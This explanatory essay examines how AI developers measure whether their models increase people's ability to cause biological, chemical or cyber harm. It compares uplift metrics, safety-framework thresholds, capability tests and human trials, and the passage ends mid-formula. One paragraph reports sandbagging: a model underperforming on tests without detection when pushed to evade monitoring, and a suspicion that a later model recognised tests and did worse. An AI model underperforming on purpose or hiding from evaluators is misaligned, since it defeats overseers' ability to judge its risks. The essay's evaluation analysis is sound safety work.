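# Why most AI developers do not measure how much their systems help people cause harm

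## What does it mean for an AI system to increase a person's ability to cause harm?

Uplift is the change in what a person can achieve with an AI system, compared with what they could achieve using only existing tools. For anyone with an internet connection, those tools include search engines, scientific papers, textbooks and a great deal of free software. In AI safety, the word mostly concerns misuse. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can explain laboratory methods, write working software and draft persuasive text. Their developers worry that someone could use these abilities to build a biological weapon, break into computer networks or manipulate the public.

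*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, defines harmful uplift as the advantage a determined user gets from a model beyond what public documents, search engines and off-the-shelf software provide. Nobody can observe this advantage directly, because a person who has done a task with the model cannot then do it for the first time without it. Researchers therefore give the same task to two groups of similar people, one with the model and one with ordinary tools, and measure the difference in their results. The result of the group without the model is the baseline.

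Organisations do not all use the word in this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposal for common standards in such experiments, lists several conflicting senses. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, use it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The British government's AI Security Institute uses it to mean helping bad actors with harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has applied it to the improvement of one model version over another, a comparison that does not involve a person.

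### A dangerous answer and a more dangerous user

A model can give a dangerous answer without making the person who receives it more dangerous. Suppose that someone asks a model how to grow a certain pathogen and it gives correct instructions. If the person would have found the same instructions in a textbook within an hour, the model has saved them at most an hour. If they lack the manual skill to follow the instructions, the answer has not increased their ability to cause harm. A model might also help a beginner get past repeated failures, by explaining jargon and suggesting why an experiment did not work, without ever writing a sentence that an expert would flag.

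Most of the evidence developers gather concerns the model's output. A capability test measures what the model does without a human user, such as answering biology questions or working through a computing task with software tools. In red-teaming, specialists try to get a model to produce harmful output. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that these exercises end as soon as the harmful content appears, and that the reports on them rarely cover what a motivated person could have done with a web search.

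An uplift study measures how access to a model changes what people can do. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes an ambitious version called threat simulation. Novices work through a simulation of the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the assessors measure how much access to the model raises the success rate.

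A model's score on a capability test is not enough to calculate how much the model helps people. Suppose a model scores 80% on questions about laboratory technique. People who use it may do worse than the model does alone, because they may ask the wrong question, misread the reply or distrust a correct one. They may also do better, if they catch its mistakes. The score also does not measure how well people do without the model, so the model could help its users a lot, make no difference or make them worse at the task.

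### Ratio and difference

To express uplift as a number, Vaccaro and colleagues propose a ratio:

U = (performance with AI) / (performance without AI)

A value of 1 means that the model made no difference, and a value of 5 means that people performed five times as well with it. Values below 1 are possible too, for instance when people follow bad advice. The obvious alternative is to subtract:

D = (performance with AI) − (performance without AI)

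The two measures can make the same result look very different. The table below shows some invented cases in which performance is the share of people who succeed at a task.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | U | D (percentage points) | Additional successes per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 5 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 5 | 0.04 | 4 |
| 50% | 70% | 1.4 | 20 | 2,000 |
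| 0% | 1% | undefined | 1 | 100 |
| 0% | 60% | undefined | 60 | 6,000 |

In the first two rows the model multiplies the success rate by five, but this produces 2,000 additional successes in one case and four in the other. Even four could matter enormously if success means starting an epidemic, though they would matter little if it means defacing a website. The expected additional harm is the number of attempts, times D, times the harm each success does, and a study of uplift measures only D.

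An analyst who has an estimate of the existing risk can multiply it by the ratio U. If U is 5, a yearly risk of one in 10,000 becomes five in 10,000. This works only if the number of attempts stays the same, which is doubtful, since an easier task may attract more people.

Vaccaro and colleagues consider it an advantage that the ratio, U, has no units, because this allows comparison across accuracy, speed and ratings of quality. This seems too generous for ratings. If participants score 2 without the model and 4 with it on a scale from 1 to 10, U = 2. Renumbering the same scale from 0 to 9 changes the scores to 1 and 3, which gives U = 3, although the participants' work is the same. A success rate avoids this problem because it has a true zero, but it cannot exceed 100%. If 40% of people succeed unaided, U cannot exceed 2.5 even if everyone succeeds with the model. The paper gives U ≥ 5 as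 an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern, but no task with a baseline above 20% can reach it.

When nobody succeeds without the model, the denominator is zero and the ratio has no finite value. Vaccaro and colleagues write this as U = ∞ and treat it as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the model has enabled someone to do a task they could not do at all without it. They think such a result warrants the highest level of scrutiny. This reasoning is sound if the true success rate without the model is zero, but an experiment can record no successes even when the true rate is higher. If the true rate were 25%, a group of ten people would still produce no successes about 6% of the time. U would then be infinite whether one person in ten succeeded with the model or nine did. The difference between the observed success rates would be 10 percentage points in the first case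 and 90 in the second. A study that publishes both success rates, with the number of participants behind each, lets readers calculate either measure and judge how far to trust it.

### Users, tasks and safeguards

A model's uplift depends on who is using it. A novice lacks the knowledge and practical skill for most dangerous work, so an explanation of standard methods may help a good deal. A trained scientist already knows those methods and stands to gain more from help with unfamiliar or specialised problems. An organised group can divide the labour, buy equipment and hire people, so a model helps it most by doing the work of an expert it could not recruit.

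An average over participants of mixed skill can hide how much a model helps novices. Suppose that a model raises novices' success rate from 0% to 10% and leaves experts' at 60%. In a sample with equal numbers of each, the average rises from 30% to 35%, a ratio of less than 1.2, even though the task has become possible for novices. It is therefore useful that OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested both biology experts and students. The people of interest are also unusually persistent. Vaccaro and colleagues note that safety research has to consider the worst case, a determined bad actor, whereas ordinary research on how people use AI considers the typical user.

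The choice of task matters as much. Biologists distinguish wet-lab work, which involves physical materials, from in silico work, which is done on a computer or on paper, and a model that helps with the second may not help with the first. In an imaginary project with two steps, planning and laboratory work, whose chances of success are independent, a model might raise the chance of success in planning from 20% to 80% but leave the chance in the laboratory at 1%. The chance of completing the whole project would rise from 0.2% to 0.8%. That is still a fourfold increase, but the gain is 0.6 percentage points, compared with 60 for planning alone. The Frontier Model Forum calls a step like the laboratory work a bottleneck, and some assessments focus on whether a model can remove one. If the model also raised the chance of success in the laboratory from 1% to 3%, the whole project would succeed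 2.4% of the time, twelve times as often as without the model. Because gains at successive steps multiply, a study of one step can understate the total effect as easily as overstate it.

Results also depend on whether the developer has switched off the model's safeguards. Public versions of models refuse many dangerous requests, and some developers add classifiers, separate programs that detect and block such requests and the answers to them. A study with safeguards on estimates how much help an ordinary customer can get. A study with safeguards off estimates how much help would be available to someone who bypassed them or stole the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a strong argument that neither use of their products nor theft of the weights will make individuals and small teams significantly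 more likely to cause a catastrophe. If a study finds no uplift from a model that refused half the questions, the refusals may be working, but the finding is weak evidence about what the model could do without them.

Uplift also depends on practice, the software tools connected to the model, and any further training of the model for a particular purpose. Each measurement of uplift applies to one combination of these factors.

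### How companies write uplift into their policies

Since September 2023, some developers have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities a company watches for and what it does when they appear. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counted twelve frameworks. Nine of them contain capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. Companies usually publish the test results relevant to a threshold in the system card, a report released with a new model.

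OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its thresholds for biological weapons by the help a model gives people. A model reaches the High level when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. This means help beyond what they could get from unlimited use of the tools that existed in 2021. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". A model reaches the next level, Critical, when it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

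Anthropic sets its first threshold at systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential and deploy them. Its second threshold concerns novel weapons and a team with, for example, millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs. A model crosses this threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that the team would otherwise have to recruit from a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic revised this second threshold in May 2026, according to its published version history (Anthropic, 2026). An older Anthropic threshold, which METR quotes, concerned moderately resourced state programmes.

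Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, both levels concern help to actors with low to medium resources, but one covers help that would result in "significant" harm and the other "severe" harm. In its safety report on the model Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind looked for uplift "leading to additional expected harm", which is closer to the difference D than to the ratio U. The company said its estimates of such harm were highly uncertain because of a lack of historical and empirical data.

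These definitions fix the baseline in the past. OpenAI specifies the tools of 2021. A footnote to Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The previous version of Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted by METR, specified a baseline without generative AI. The date matters because small increases accumulate. If the success rate at some task rises from 1% to 2%, then 4%, then 8% over three generations of models, each generation has U = 2 relative to the one before, but the last has U = 8 relative to the original tools. If an experiment's control group uses a present-day search engine with AI-written summaries, the experiment does not measure the increase OpenAI describes.

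Cyberattack thresholds can instead be defined by what a model does on its own. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity covers a model that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems "without human intervention". A capability test addresses this threshold directly, since the definition includes no user whose performance could be compared with and without the model. OpenAI first placed a model at this level in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026. The wording may soon change, as *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the framework was on the way.

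None of the biological thresholds quoted above includes a number. "Meaningful" and "significantly" could refer to a ratio, a difference or an expert's overall impression. Microsoft argues, in the passage that METR reproduces, that qualitative thresholds leave room for flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing. But with such thresholds, two companies could obtain the same result, a rise from 5% to 25% among people with undergraduate science degrees, and disagree about whether it crosses the threshold.

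## What do AI companies test, and what do those tests leave out?

Companies decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold mainly by testing the model on its own. The broadest comparison of these tests is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and asked seven independent experts to grade it.

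Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, five of the nine companies, had published results of both cybersecurity tests and biological or chemical tests for a recent model. The institute found no mention of either kind of test for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or the French company Mistral. The Chinese developer Z.ai had run a final round of safety evaluations on the released version of GLM-5 but gave no details. It published a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a set of tasks in which models look for flaws in open-source software, but it did so to advertise the model's ability, not to assess its risks. The experts gave no company more than a C+ for risk assessment, and DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral failed.

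The Index covers only what companies disclose. The institute used public documents and a survey answered by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai, and it had to assume that official reports were truthful. A company that tested its model thoroughly and published nothing would look the same as one that ran no tests. A company that discloses nothing may also start to do so later. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight developers for the research organisation Epoch AI. They knew of no published information about biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. A year later, the Index found some for xAI but none for the other three.

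### Questions, computing tasks and expert probing

The companies that publish results use a few main kinds of test. The table shows which of these tests the Index records for one model from each company: Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic), GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind), Muse Spark (Meta) and Grok 4.1 (xAI). Some of these models already have successors, so the table describes practice in the first half of 2026.

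| Kind of test | What the model does | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets | Answers questions about facts, methods or failed experiments | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Meta, xAI |
| Agentic tasks | Works through a task in many steps with software tools | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
| Biological design | Designs DNA or proteins, or predicts how they will behave | Anthropic, OpenAI | – |
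| Open-ended probing | Responds to specialists who look for dangerous help | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Anthropic, OpenAI |

AI companies rely heavily on question sets to test their models in biology. By Ho and Berg's count in 2025, automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg thought most highly of the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It asks how to fix problems in laboratory work with viruses, and its questions are supposed to have no answer on the internet. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Ho and Berg were less impressed by ProtocolQA, which asks models to find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, because a person attempting the work could look up the correct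 protocol.

OpenAI's set of biological tests has grown over the past year. The system card for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, contained four: one on virology, an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, one on practical know-how and one on troubleshooting. The company kept all four for GPT-5.5 and added design tasks, such as writing DNA sequences that particular proteins will attach to. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's descriptions of two new tests for GPT-6.2, which the company released in November 2026. Bio-Probe uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test the model's estimates of the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. In EUREKA-Bench, the model develops new computational methods for problems such as predicting protein stability, and OpenAI grades novelty separately from accuracy.

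The new tests deal with one weakness of the old ones, because a model can't have memorised the outcome of an unpublished experiment. But they are about original research, which matters most for OpenAI's Critical threshold, where the user is an expert developing a new threat. They are less relevant to whether a novice could use a model to reproduce a known threat.

Cybersecurity tests are closer to the harm itself. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 4.7 could reproduce known software vulnerabilities, in 1,507 tasks, and whether it could turn crashes in part of the Firefox browser into working attacks. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 15 simulated computer networks and had it search for flaws in widely used, well-defended software. An attack on a program either works or doesn't, so evaluators need little judgement to score it.

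OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity also involves no human user. The company placed GPT-5.5 below it because the model could not independently produce complete attacks on well-defended real targets. It reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-6.2. According to Infobae's news report *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), the larger version of GPT-6.2 ran arbitrary code in 53.5% of attempts on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its JavaScript engine, compared with 31.5% for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In a separate evaluation by the security firm Irregular, it found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, although it did not solve the 15 hardest challenges. These results are direct evidence about autonomous attacks but much weaker evidence about how much the model would help a moderately skilled hacker.

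### How hard the companies try

A model may score low because it lacks an ability or because the evaluators failed to bring it out. To avoid the second problem, companies use elicitation techniques, such as giving the model software tools, more computing time or several attempts, and some test a version trained not to refuse. The Future of Life Institute's Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta described several such techniques. xAI reported only that it had tested versions without safeguards, and the other four companies reported nothing about elicitation. Anthropic and Meta also used versions without refusals in their biological tests, while OpenAI gave outside testers versions that refused less. The Index lists no equivalent for Google DeepMind.

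The number of attempts can change a result completely. If a model has a probability p of solving a task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A system that succeeds on 10% of independent attempts has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 12. OpenAI reported how often GPT-5.5 solved hacking challenges within 12 attempts, and Meta reported results for up to 30 attempts on one set of challenges. Google DeepMind once raised a reported score on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts.

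Whether it is reasonable to score a model on the best of 12 answers depends on the task. Someone trying to break into a computer can run 12 programs and keep the one that works. But a person given 12 explanations of a failed experiment may need weeks in a laboratory to find out which is right, so the score would overstate the help they get.

Scores also depend on smaller choices, such as whether a model can use tools and how long it reasons. In October 2026, OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on a SecureBio test from 61.6% to 59.2% because the model had used web search and the models in the comparison had not. Meta ran its more sensitive biological tests of Muse Spark without external tools and regarded the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities. More computing time doesn't always raise scores. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on cybersecurity tasks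 in Deep Think, a mode meant for longer reasoning, than without it.

A newer problem is that a model may do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model could underperform on tests without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitoring. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. It scored slightly lower than its predecessor on OpenAI's biological tests for the High threshold, but improved greatly on a biological evaluation by an outside group, Sequitur Research. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and was less inclined to do well. That is possible, but the evidence is thin. OpenAI's finding concerns what an earlier model could do when pushed, and the two evaluations may have disagreed because they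 tested different skills.

### From a question set to a threshold

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for biology and drug development, to approved organisations. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) includes enough of the published results to show how OpenAI got from a set of questions to a conclusion about a threshold.

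OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, to develop one of the tests, which covers knowledge relevant to biological threats. This appears to be the Gryphon test that OpenAI used for GPT-5.5. That test consists of multiple-choice questions on troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (practical know-how that written protocols tend to omit) across five stages of creating a biological threat.

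OpenAI asked each model every question 32 times and took the most frequent answer. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 78.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.3%. Since the two models have identical weights, the 15-point gap can't come from a difference in knowledge. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and Rosalind 9.4%.

Next, OpenAI corrected for refusals by counting each one as a correct answer, because safety training may hide an ability the model still has. This raised Rosalind's score from 78.3% to 85.0%. The score rose by less than the full 9.4 points, presumably because a model can refuse some of the 32 attempts and still give the right answer most often. The correction is deliberately cautious, because the model would probably have got some of the refused questions wrong.

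OpenAI then compared the adjusted score with an "indicative threshold" of 80% for High capability. Rosalind exceeded the thresholds on three of four such tests, and the company kept it at High.

OpenAI draws a conclusion about human users only at this last step. The earlier numbers all describe answers to questions, while the High level requires meaningful help that enables a novice to create a known threat. The calculation does not link a score of 80% to how many novices would succeed because of the model. OpenAI acknowledged part of this when it wrote that the tests measure specific capabilities and are not a complete examination of the ability to cause biological harm.

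The inference rests mostly on comparisons with experts. For its troubleshooting test, OpenAI collected answers from 12 people with PhDs, and the 80th-percentile score among them was 36.4%. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* states that the July 2026 model scored higher than any human expert on each of SecureBio's four sets of knowledge questions. A novice could therefore plausibly get better advice in writing from such a model than from most specialists, but these comparisons do not show whether the novice could use that advice.

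### The missing links between a score and a user

Most published test suites lack four things that would connect a model's score to how much the model increases a person's ability to cause harm: a baseline, a human user, physical work, and a predetermined result that would change the company's decision.

#### No baseline

Many tests include human scores, but these usually come from experts. Expert scores help show how hard a test is, but they can't replace the results of novices using ordinary tools. The virologists' score of 22.1% comes closest to such a baseline, because they had internet access. It suggests that the answers are hard to find with a web search, even for someone who knows what to search for. But it measures only how well people answer questions, and novices might fail at a project for reasons the questions don't cover.

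Google DeepMind has partly filled this gap. Its report on Gemini 3 Pro, which the Gemini 3.1 Pro card refers to, describes dangerous scenarios that experts designed for each stage of an attack, and compares the model's help with what was available on the web. Anthropic asked the specialists who probed Claude Opus 4.7 to rate uplift on a fixed scale. Both companies get only an expert's estimate of how much the model would help somebody else, though this is better than no comparison.

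#### No human user

How much a model helps can depend heavily on the user. In Anthropic's testing of Claude Opus 4.7, nine biologists and two chemists tried to get help with catastrophic scenarios. They praised the model's ability to bring together published research, but found it overconfident about whether steps would work and in need of "significant guidance" in these scenarios. Experts can provide that guidance, but a novice may not notice that the model needs it.

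OpenAI tried to imitate a less skilled user when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra. It invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a version without safeguards and told them to keep their prompts minimal and open-ended, as an adversary without specialist knowledge might. They judged the model weak at devising new biological threats. This seems a sensible way to check whether the model offers dangerous ideas without detailed prompting, but it is a poor substitute for testing actual novices, because experts can't forget what they know when they decide which reply to pursue. Two testers are also too few to show much about how different users would fare.

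The Future of Life Institute found no new trial of biological uplift for any of the nine models it compared, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had run or taken part in such studies with earlier models. Google DeepMind does, however, measure manipulation by having people talk to the model and comparing changes in their beliefs with those in a group that had no AI.

#### No physical execution

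Ho and Berg argued in 2025 that biological evaluations largely failed to address the objections of the people most sceptical of the risk. These sceptics point to two obstacles, which are manual skill that takes practice to acquire and well-equipped laboratories that are expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. Multiple-choice questions don't test whether someone can overcome either obstacle. Ho and Berg thought the objection could be overstated, because expert virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles and a fair number of people already have access to suitable laboratories. Still, they thought a full answer to the sceptics would require at least physical experiments, and even those might not settle how large the risk is.

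More recent tests have come closer to real laboratory work. Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could do by itself. The model had to plan changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate instruments, handle samples and recover from mistakes, in work that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. The simulation assumed an advanced and well-resourced facility, so the test is most relevant to a future in which models run automated laboratories, or to an organisation that already owns one. But it assumes equipment that the sceptics say an amateur would lack, and software does the manual work that an amateur would have to learn.

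OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* does describe work with real materials, though it is a research report rather than a threshold test. Laboratory tests with a partner, Onava, found evidence that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs attached to five different targets. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. This is good evidence that the model's designs can work outside a computer, but it doesn't show whether an amateur could make the proteins, because the designs went to people who already knew how to make and test them.

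#### No result that would change the decision

A test can guide a decision only if some possible result would change that decision. In 2025 it was often hard to tell what that result would be. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three of the company's four biological tests, yet OpenAI rated it below "High" without explaining what score would have earned that rating. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't consistently help with the hardest stages of an attack, but the company's published results came from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

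Ho and Berg pointed out that a model that does badly on these tests probably adds little risk, but a good score is ambiguous because the tests are much simpler than the real task. By 2025, models were doing well on most of them. The companies have largely assumed the worst when scores are ambiguous. Anthropic, for example, strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out serious uplift. Ho and Berg considered that decision largely justified, even though they did not think the evaluations were strong evidence that the model could enable an amateur to build a weapon.

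Some later reports are clearer. OpenAI's indicative thresholds let readers see which tests a model has passed. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its capability levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, but the company concluded from additional testing that the model remained below the capability level. xAI, however, assigned Grok 4.1 no risk level, so it stated no conclusion from the model's scores.

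A published risk threshold is useful only if a test result could reach it. In one of Anthropic's studies with human participants, the threshold for significant additional risk was five times a baseline of 25%. As Ho and Berg pointed out, reaching it would require a score of 125%, and Anthropic didn't state whether its scale went that high.

The gap is now widest at the upper biological threshold. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in biology, and did the same for the next family of models (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026) and for GPT-6.2. It has begun preparing for models that reach Critical and is developing four scenarios to guide its safeguards. Sequitur's simulated laboratory project is one of the few tests hard enough to be relevant to that level. But in the passage Turner quotes, OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have an indicative threshold for "concerning uplift" on this test, so outsiders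 cannot tell what score would be a reason to move a model from High to Critical.

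## Which developers have run studies with human participants, and what did they find?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon have run controlled experiments on whether their models help people with harmful tasks. Google DeepMind has drawn on a laboratory trial run by an outside group and runs its own experiments on manipulation. The Future of Life Institute found no such work by xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. Vaccaro and colleagues also found none by these five companies in their review of nine evaluations, eight of which were by developers.

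Whether "most" developers neglect uplift therefore depends on whether a single study counts as measuring it. Half of these ten companies have run or used at least one relevant study, but far fewer keep doing so. The Future of Life Institute found no trial of any of the nine flagship models in its 2026 Index. A year earlier, its *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one trial for Anthropic and none for the other six companies.

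| Company | Controlled studies with human participants | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Several biological trials and one chemical trial, 2025–2026 | None for Claude Opus 4.7; a new trial for Claude Mythos 5; none described for Mythos 5.1 |
| OpenAI | One biological study of GPT-4, 2024 | None found for GPT-5.5 |
| Meta | One biological and chemical study and one cybersecurity study of Llama 3, 2024 | None found for Muse Spark |
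| Google DeepMind | Used an external laboratory trial that included Gemini 2.5 Pro | Manipulation study only for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Amazon | One study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear planning, 2026 | – |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | None found | None found |

The Index's count of zero leaves out Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview from earlier in 2026 because the Index covers only one model per company. It also excludes Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments, which appear under a different heading. Anthropic published results of a new controlled trial within a week of the Index's cut-off date of 3 June. Even so, Anthropic is the only company in the table that has tested how much successive models help people with biological tasks.

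### GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI's study from January 2024 had 100 participants, 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students, who worked on research tasks related to creating a biological threat. In each group, 25 people could use GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the other 25 had only the internet. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. Vaccaro and colleagues summarise the result as U = 1.15, a single figure that does not show that experts gained more than students.

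None of this was statistically significant by OpenAI's analysis, and critics objected to how the company had corrected for making many comparisons. Researchers make such corrections because a study with many outcomes will often find a difference in one of them by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a common and strict method, divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For example, measuring five outcomes in two groups makes ten comparisons, which lowers the threshold to 0.5%. Small studies of real but modest effects will usually fail to meet that threshold.

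Vaccaro and colleagues think that strict corrections can hide real risks, and that in this field missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so they recommend publishing both corrected and uncorrected results. This seems sensible, since a correction changes what counts as significant but not the estimated effect. OpenAI's estimates suggest that GPT-4 gave experts modest help, though the study was too small to be confident of this. It is the only one of the nine evaluations for which the review records that data are available, so readers can check the results themselves.

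Meta ran two studies of Llama 3. In one, participants planned chemical or biological attacks. In the other, 62 internal volunteers attempted a cybersecurity challenge with and without the model. Meta reported no significant uplift in either study.

Testing the same people with and without the model, as Meta did for cybersecurity, prevents differences in skill between groups from distorting the result. But if everyone works without the model first, they may do better the second time because of practice, or worse because the second challenge is harder. An average gain or loss then mixes the effects of the model and the order.

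GPT-4 and Llama 3 are several generations old, so the results of studies on them are not a good guide to what OpenAI's and Meta's current models can do. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of a randomised uplift trial by OpenAI since the GPT-5 system card, and none in Meta's report on Muse Spark.

### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic's controlled trials have mostly involved written plans or laboratory protocols. The table combines figures from Vaccaro and colleagues, the Future of Life Institute and Anthropic's system cards. A "critical failure" is a mistake that would make a protocol fail on its own.

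| Task | Model | People with the model | People with internet only | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon acquisition plan | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not listed | Not listed | U = 2.1, significant |
| Same, later trial | Claude Opus 4 | 8–10 | 8–10 | U = 2.5, significant |
| Same, later trial | Claude Sonnet 4 | 8–10 | 8–10 | U = 1.7, not significant |
| Same, later trial | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8–10 | 8–10 | U = 1.5, not significant |
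| Virus protocol | Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 11 | U = 1.97; 5.6 critical failures |
| Virus protocol | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6 | 6.6 critical failures |
| Virus protocol | Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 6 | U ≈ 1.7; 4.3 critical failures |
| Chemical agent plan | Claude Mythos 5 | 7 | 3 | "Significant uplift" |

In the planning trials, participants drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute described one of these trials in July 2025, apparently the one that tested Opus 4. Anthropic hired participants through two contractors and gave them up to two days. The control group had basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

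Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an uplift of U = 2.1 in one trial and U = 1.5 in the next. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the participants, the conditions, the grading or chance. That difference is larger than the one between 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the first trial and 2.5 for Opus 4 in the second, so those two figures don't show that uplift grew. The comparison within the later trial, between 1.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.5 for Opus 4, is better evidence that Opus 4 was more helpful.

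Even that comparison is uncertain with eight to ten people in a group. For example, if one group of ten averages 25% and another 45%, and individual scores typically differ from their group's average by 20 points, the estimated gain is 20 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 39. The model could therefore make almost no difference or more than double the score. A significant result for Opus 4 and a non-significant one for Sonnet 4 also don't establish that the two models differ, because one estimate may have fallen just above the significance threshold and the other just below.

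### What the published summaries omit

Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed eight developer studies. Their review gives no sample size for four of them and no numerical result for four. Anthropic ran two of the studies without a numerical result. One compared how well three groups of ten people answered questions relevant to weapons risks, and the other gave three groups of eight people a task about acquiring an infectious virus.

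The review describes both results as "not significant". In groups this small, that could mean the model made no difference, or that it doubled people's scores but individual results varied too widely for the test to detect it. Without the averages and the spread of scores, a reader can't tell these possibilities apart or combine the result with those of other small trials, so the study adds almost nothing to what is known.

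Some of the missing sample sizes have since appeared elsewhere. Vaccaro and colleagues list the size of the Opus 4.5 virus trial as not provided, but Anthropic reports 10 people with the model and 11 without it in the later system card for Mythos Preview.

The implications of a ratio of 2 would also depend on the grading rubrics. A plan could score 60% because most of it would work, or because it covers many steps but fails at the one the whole plan depends on.

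### A protocol for recovering a virus

Anthropic's virus trials are its most informative studies because the company published the size of each group and an absolute standard as well as a comparison. Biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or biodefence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. The virus was difficult to work with, though methods for doing so were already public. Graders awarded up to 96 points and checked for 18 possible critical failures.

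Anthropic reported that participants using Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group with only internet access, scoring an average of 64% of the available points compared with 37%. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable, and the Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3. The best protocol had two critical failures, so none would have worked as written.

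The ratio alone is an unreliable measure of progress between models. Mythos Preview's ratio of about 1.7 is lower than Opus 4.5's 1.97, yet its users made fewer critical mistakes. The two trials had separate control groups, and a strong or weak control group changes the ratio regardless of the model. Counts of critical mistakes are also hard to compare. Opus 4.6 is newer than Opus 4.5, but its users made more critical mistakes, 6.6 compared with 5.6. Anthropic points out that the Opus 4.6 group had three days to use their 16 hours, while the Opus 4.5 group had four.

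The absence of a complete protocol is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If a proportion p of similar biologists could succeed with the model, the chance that none of 12 participants would do so is

(1 − p)^12

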